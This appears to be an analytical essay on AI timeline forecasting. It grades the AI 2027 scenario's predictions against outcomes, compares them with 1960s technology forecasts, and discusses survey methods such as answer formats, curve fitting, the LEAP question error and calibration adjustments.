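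That figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the scenario, at $20 billion a year against $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% of the predicted pace, and the median was 84%, though they think those numbers are less informative. The length of coding tasks got two grades because the chart published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the published chart and 104% of the pace in a corrected one.

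The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% rested mostly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are poor measures of what AI does in the world. The speed-up that AI gives to AI companies' own software research, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*, was 17% of the prediction. Defenders of the scenario replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. It had done so by a wide margin in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

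By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their biggest error was that the scenario had far more Americans worrying about AI than polls found. It also had China pooling its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, which hadn't happened.

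Lifland and colleagues inferred a research speed-up of 1.7 times at Anthropic in November, about five months earlier than in the scenario. Within nine months, the speed-up of research had gone from the scenario's most exaggerated prediction to one that was too cautious. This is the most important item in the grading, but also the hardest to check. The estimate relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR estimated that research was moving at twice its historical speed, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure was 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI was only about 1.2, and the five-month lead might vanish.

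### Too early in the 1960s, too late now

Some of the contrast with the 1960s comes from differences in scoring. Kahn and Wiener set a single deadline, so an invention that arrived in 1975 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999, and their list could be wrong only by being too optimistic. The RAND panels gave dates that could prove too early or too late, and they look far too optimistic mainly because so much of what they expected never happened.

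The forecasts also covered different lengths of time. A forecaster can underestimate progress over the next two years and overestimate it over the next thirty if progress is fast at first and then stops at an unforeseen obstacle, as it did with aircraft. An engineer in 1950 who underestimated the jets of 1960 could still have expected passengers to fly in rockets by 2000. Short-range errors since 2022 therefore don't show that AGI forecasts are also too late.

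The 2022 tournament suggests that forecasters have not simply become more timid since the 1960s, because the same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. The median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power were $4.50 per kilogram from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups expected machines to remove 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year, respectively, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In these examples the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate, so it's hard to credit them with better judgement on either subject.

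Hydrogen plants have to be built, financed and connected to customers, much like the Moon bases and undersea mines on the 1960s lists, whereas software can do better on a test without any of that. The AI forecasts that expected change too soon tend to involve other people's behaviour, such as public worry about AI or agents joining the workforce. Revenue is a big exception, because it depends on millions of customers and still exceeded nearly everyone's forecast.

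### Does the computing record carry over to AGI?

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for computing and communication did best of all those on their list, which Albright attributed to cost and performance trends that were already visible and self-sustaining. AI now has similar trends, and they are measured far more closely than computing was in 1967. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. The recent record favours expecting such trends to continue. A rule that simply extrapolated the trend beat the individual forecasters in the tournament, and Todd's worst errors came from assuming that a fast trend would slow down. If METR is right about Anthropic, the feedback loop in which each advance helps to produce the next has also become tighter than it ever was for chips.

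But most of the old forecasts that succeeded were about products. A forecaster who named the pocket telephone in 1967 knew what it had to do, and only had to judge when the parts would be small and cheap enough. Nobody can specify what AGI requires that clearly. Forecasters can use trends in compute and task length to estimate how fast AI is improving, but not how much more it must improve to reach AGI. The AI Futures Project admits that it doesn't know which task length, if any, would amount to an Automated Coder. The 1960s forecasts closest to AGI failed. RAND's machine with an IQ above 150 arrived about 35 years later than forecast, while networks and terminals, in the same field, arrived roughly on time.

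In the 2025 survey, too, respondents who expected HLMI later forecast test scores as accurately as those who expected it sooner. The AI Futures Project remarks that respondents were about right on the scores and expected HLMI around 2030, which would naively put HLMI on track for 2030, but the scores don't favor that date over later ones. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects it decades later. People like them can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs about the risks of the coming century.

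Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper gives a reason why the remaining distance to AGI could be long. They distinguish grind, which needs known methods and enough people and money, from insight, which needs an idea nobody has had yet. A company can schedule grind, usually with tolerable delays, but nobody can schedule an insight, and growth in computing power doesn't show how many insights are still needed. On this view, the home computer was mostly grind after 1967, while machine translation with correct grammar had to wait for neural networks.

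The 2026 proofs weaken this argument. Todd's 7% came partly from expecting a gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights", which is very close to Armstrong and Sotala's distinction. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. Models that had improved through more compute and better training produced results that had seemed to require insight, less than two years after researchers had put such results thirty years away. Some problems that seem to need insight may only need more routine work than people can do.

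Mathematics may suit this approach unusually well, though, because a proof can be checked. A system can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and train on the successes. Much of the professional work that LEAP's definition of AGI covers gives slow and disputed feedback. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment plan was good, and a manager may never learn whether a decision was. If AI will carry skills over from checkable work to the rest, it makes sense to treat an AGI forecast as a computing forecast and trust the trends, but if each field needs its own data or ideas, the benchmark record is probably a poor guide to the date.

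The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

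## How to ask for AI arrival dates

We have to wait to find out whether AGI forecasts are right, but the people who collect them can stop adding errors of their own. Some of those errors are larger than the drift that repeated surveys have found.

### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts asks for dates in two randomly assigned formats. Half of its respondents get the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and name the number of years until the milestone is that likely to have arrived. The other half get numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 40 or 50, and give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, for people who named years, and after 34 years, in 2057, for people who gave probabilities.

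Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so the two groups presumably had similar beliefs. Yet the gap between their answers is larger than the 13-year shift in the survey's overall median between 2022 and 2023.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same split in answers about retail sales jobs. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of automation by 2043 was 50%. Among people who named years, only about 15% said the chance would reach 50% later than 2043.

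It's hard to know which format comes closer to what people believe. Someone asked for the chance of AI within 40 years may take 40 years as a normal time to wait, while someone asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% may start by imagining an early breakthrough. The safest course is to use both formats in every wave, in the same proportions, as AI Impacts does. A team that used one format in its first survey and the other in its second could record a shift of 17 years even if nobody had changed their mind.

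### From three answers to a curve

Suppose Gita and Hugo answered two versions of the HLMI question in October 2023. Gita was asked for years and said 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. Hugo was asked for probabilities and said 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Their answers are the real median replies to each version.

The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three answers is a gamma distribution. It makes the relative chance of arrival after t years proportional to

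t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. If F(t) is the resulting chance of arrival within t years, the best curve for Gita is the one with the smallest value of

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

That gives a k of about 1.6 and a θ of about 15.5 years. The same procedure for Hugo gives about 1.3 and 39.

| | Stated probabilities | Fitted curve at the same points | 50% date on the curve |
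|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 10%, 50%, 90% | 9%, 50%, 90% | 2043 |
| Hugo | 10%, 30%, 50% | 13%, 27%, 51% | 2062 |

Hugo said 50% within 40 years, but his curve reaches 50% in about 38 and a half, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Averaging the two curves year by year, as Grace and colleagues do, gives a group median of 2050, a date neither forecaster named.

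Some fits were much worse than Hugo's. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match each respondent's three answers exactly, but this hardly changed the group's result because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method of averaging matters more. If three respondents give HLMI a 60%, 5% and 1% chance of arriving by some year, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski found that the median is below the mean in the early years and above it later, so using the median makes the group look more certain of a narrower range of dates. He used the median, mostly for convenience, and had very low confidence that it was an improvement. For the full automation of labour, answers for 2080 and 2100 split into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so any average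 describes almost none of the respondents.

His largest change was to combine the questions about all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (full automation of labour), whose median dates were 69 years apart. He treated them as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight.

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
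| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

When he keeps the questions separate, his methods give median dates very similar to the original ones. For occupations, his rerun gives 2110, compared with the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes mainly from combining the questions.

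By the original method, the median HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Comparing the published 2022 median with Adamczewski's 2073 for 2023 would instead show it moving 13 years later. AI Impacts plans to use his code for later survey waves, so it will need to rerun the earlier waves through the same code before anyone measures drift.

Combining the questions also makes it harder to quote only the convenient one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for tasks or occupations, and six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks. But the combined number hides an inconsistency. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different people, so nobody had to reconcile a date of 2047 for every task with one of 2116 for every job. A future survey could give a random subgroup both questions, with identical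 introductions, and ask them to explain any gap.

### The LEAP scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the institute had asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress.

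In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance that the panel will choose it if it doesn't. Suppose too that 90% and 20% are the shares of panellists who would choose "rapid" in each case.

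| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the score depends on the squared error? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the score depends on the absolute error? | 20% |

The institute scored the answers by squared error. A panellist with the same view of the panel who worked all this out and answered 23% would have believed that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, whereas one who misread the question and answered 23% would have meant 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, which ran to three and a half pages and didn't remind panellists at the end what they were supposed to estimate.

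The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, defended the design, arguing that researchers can objectively score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. He also gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still give a useful forecast of his peers' votes.

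titotal grants that scoring needs questions of this kind but thinks one question can't do both jobs. Two people might both answer 50%, one because she thinks rapid progress is a coin toss and the panel will judge it correctly, the other because he thinks the panel votes at random. The proposed remedy is to ask directly for the chance of rapid progress, then for the chance that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid", and then for the share of panellists who would agree if progress really was rapid. The last two can be scored later, and the first gives what readers wanted to know.

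This seems right to me, and the extra questions add little work. The error affected one of the 18 questions, and Karger argued that it did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. But few of the 18 concerned AI progress as a whole, and this was the one people were likely to quote.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP for the chance that a majority would recognise AGI. This wording avoids confusing a probability with a share of votes. The answers still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel, so also asking a direct question would help here.

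### Which year, and on what condition

The same beliefs can produce several dates. On Gita's curve, the single most likely year (the mode) is 2033, the median is 2043 and the mean is 2048. She gives only about a 22% chance that HLMI will arrive by 2033. If a reporter quoted her mode this year and her median next year, her forecast would appear to have moved back a decade even though her beliefs had not changed.

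Something like this happened to *AI 2027*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and 2027 stayed in the title as the most likely year. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, TechCentral.ie reported that the forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline.

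Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but by less than such comparisons imply. His median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's median for automated coding went from 2030 to early 2032, although the two coding milestones differ slightly. The AI Futures Project complained about such comparisons in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. These newspapers had also attributed the default settings on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although they reflected Lifland's view. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

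A median is better than a mode, but a single year still hides most of the forecast. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026. It peaked in 2028 with a 27% chance of AGI by then, had its median in 2030, and left a 10% chance that AGI was more than 25 years away. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, giving 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to anything later. A politician can plan with those four numbers more easily than with "2030", which Ord thinks most people would treat as the year when they can start complaining if AGI hasn't arrived.

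Readers of a group forecast also need to know how much its members disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Adamczewski suggests giving two dates and a range. The 2023 survey would then be reported as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

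Dates also rest on conditions that readers rarely see:

| Forecast | Kind of date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Most likely year | Unclear whether anyone slows AI down |
| AI Futures Project, since August 2026 | Median | AI develops as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Year when the averaged curve reaches 50% | Science continues without major disruption |
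| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Year when the averaged curve reaches 50% | No such instruction |
| LEAP, AGI | Median expert's 50% year | AGI arrives before 2100, and most panellists recognise it |

Assuming that nobody slows AI development can move a forecaster's median by years. Suppose she gives AGI a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 40% chance. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 20% = 41%. Her median is before 2029 if the question assumes no slowdown, and later if it doesn't, so whoever asks should get both conditional probabilities and the chance of a slowdown from her.

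Forecasters should also define a slowdown in advance, or they can blame any missed forecast on one. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post urged the industry to pause. If companies do pause, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### Records that show drift

Most of the doubts about drift in the earlier sections came from how people kept records. Asking the same people each time, as LEAP did with its question about AI's impact by 2040, rules out changing membership as the cause of a shift in forecasts. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought a "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

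The definition also has to stay the same from one survey to the next. When researchers find a better one, they can ask the same people about both versions on the same day. If the old wording gives 2045 and the new one 2050, the change in wording accounts for five years of any later gap between old and new surveys.

Surveys should also ask about the same calendar years each time. AI Impacts asks for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, which meant 2032, 2042 and 2062 in the 2022 wave and 2033, 2043 and 2063 in the next. As Adamczewski points out, the years change with each survey, so researchers can compare waves only by fitting curves, and they have to choose how to fit them. If AI Impacts also asked about 2040 every time, researchers could compare the raw answers. If it surveyed the same people each time as well, they could run the revision test described earlier, which looks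 for predictable changes in a forecaster's probabilities.

Forecasters should date each revision and write down the reason at the time, so that they don't forget it, as Lifland forgot why he moved his median from 2050 to 2038. They should also name a month, because "2028" alone leaves almost a year of doubt about how far a date has moved.

A useful log separates what the forecaster learned about the world from corrections to her own methods. Suppose she starts a year with a 45% chance of AGI by 2040, including 2% for that year. After a year without AGI, her forecast falls to 0.43/0.98, or 44%. A surprisingly capable new model then raises it to 50%, and fixing a mistake in her spreadsheet lowers it to 47%. Someone who saw only 45% and 47% would miss the effects of both the new model and the correction. Corrections probably change most forecasters' estimates less than new evidence does, but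 they had the larger effect in the revision that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes.

### Adjusting for a poor record

Long-range questions can't provide a track record for decades, so researchers can also ask the same people short-range questions, which can be scored sooner. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticised it partly for lacking intermediate predictions that people could check along the way. Redwood also wanted the forecast to be more precise.

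Suppose a group forecasts AGI and also answers a few hundred questions that resolve within two years. Its 90% claims come true only half the time, a record about as bad as that of Kahn and Wiener, whose "very likely" innovations came true slightly less than half the time. Its 50% claims come true 30% of the time, and its 10% claims are about right. We can replace each of its AGI probabilities with the matching success rate:

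| AGI by | What the group says | How often such claims came true | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2060 | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The median moves from 2040 to 2060 because the group's old 90% date is now its 50% date. The table has no new 90% date because the group had no claims reliable enough to base one on.

At least half of the twelve RAND forecasts from 1964 in the earlier table missed their 90% dates, which were typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% dates. Multiplying a RAND median of 20 years by 1.8 would make it 36. The twelve forecasts weren't a random sample, though, and a forecast for an invention that still doesn't exist can be wrong by far more.

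A small record can show that a group is overconfident without showing by how much. If 10 of 20 claims made with 90% confidence come true, a well-calibrated group would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tries, provided the questions are independent. But the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and so could a 90% forecast adjusted to match it. AI questions are rarely independent, because one strong model can settle several of them at once, so the real uncertainty is larger.

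The adjustment also depends on which record we use. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results, all of which happened. Correcting for that would raise the probability they give to early AGI, whereas correcting for the 1960s record would lower it. If the short-range questions are about AI test scores, we are assuming that a forecaster's errors about next year's tests have the same direction and size as their errors about AGI in 2040.

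The main objection to this method is that there is little evidence for that assumption. Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over between subjects, let alone from one-year forecasts to thirty-year ones. Superforecasters were identified by their success at predicting geopolitical events, yet Todd found that they and the general public had underestimated recent AI progress the most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that did pair benchmark questions with an HLMI date. The median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skill were mostly accurate, but that doesn't show whether the half of respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 are right.

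A direct test would need people whose short-range and long-range forecasts can both be checked and scored by the same rule. The 1960s studies don't provide this, since their short-range and long-range forecasts mostly came from different reports or covered different technologies. LEAP may eventually provide it. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. In the 2026 wave that asked for AGI dates, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Their AGI dates were 2050 and 2047, so the disagreement about software tasks should be settled long before the one about AGI.

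Short-range questions are useful even if accuracy on them doesn't carry over to long-range ones, provided the forecaster says in advance what her long-range forecast would be after each answer. Suppose she gives AGI a 45% chance by 2040 and thinks there's a 30% chance that AI will do eight-hour tasks reliably by some early date. If that happens, she would raise AGI to 70%. To be consistent, she must lower it to (0.45 − 0.3 × 0.7)/0.7, or about 34%, if it doesn't. When the date comes, anyone can check whether she moved to the number she promised. If she would stay at 45% either way, the short-range question has no bearing on her AGI date, and her score on it is a poor reason to adjust that date.
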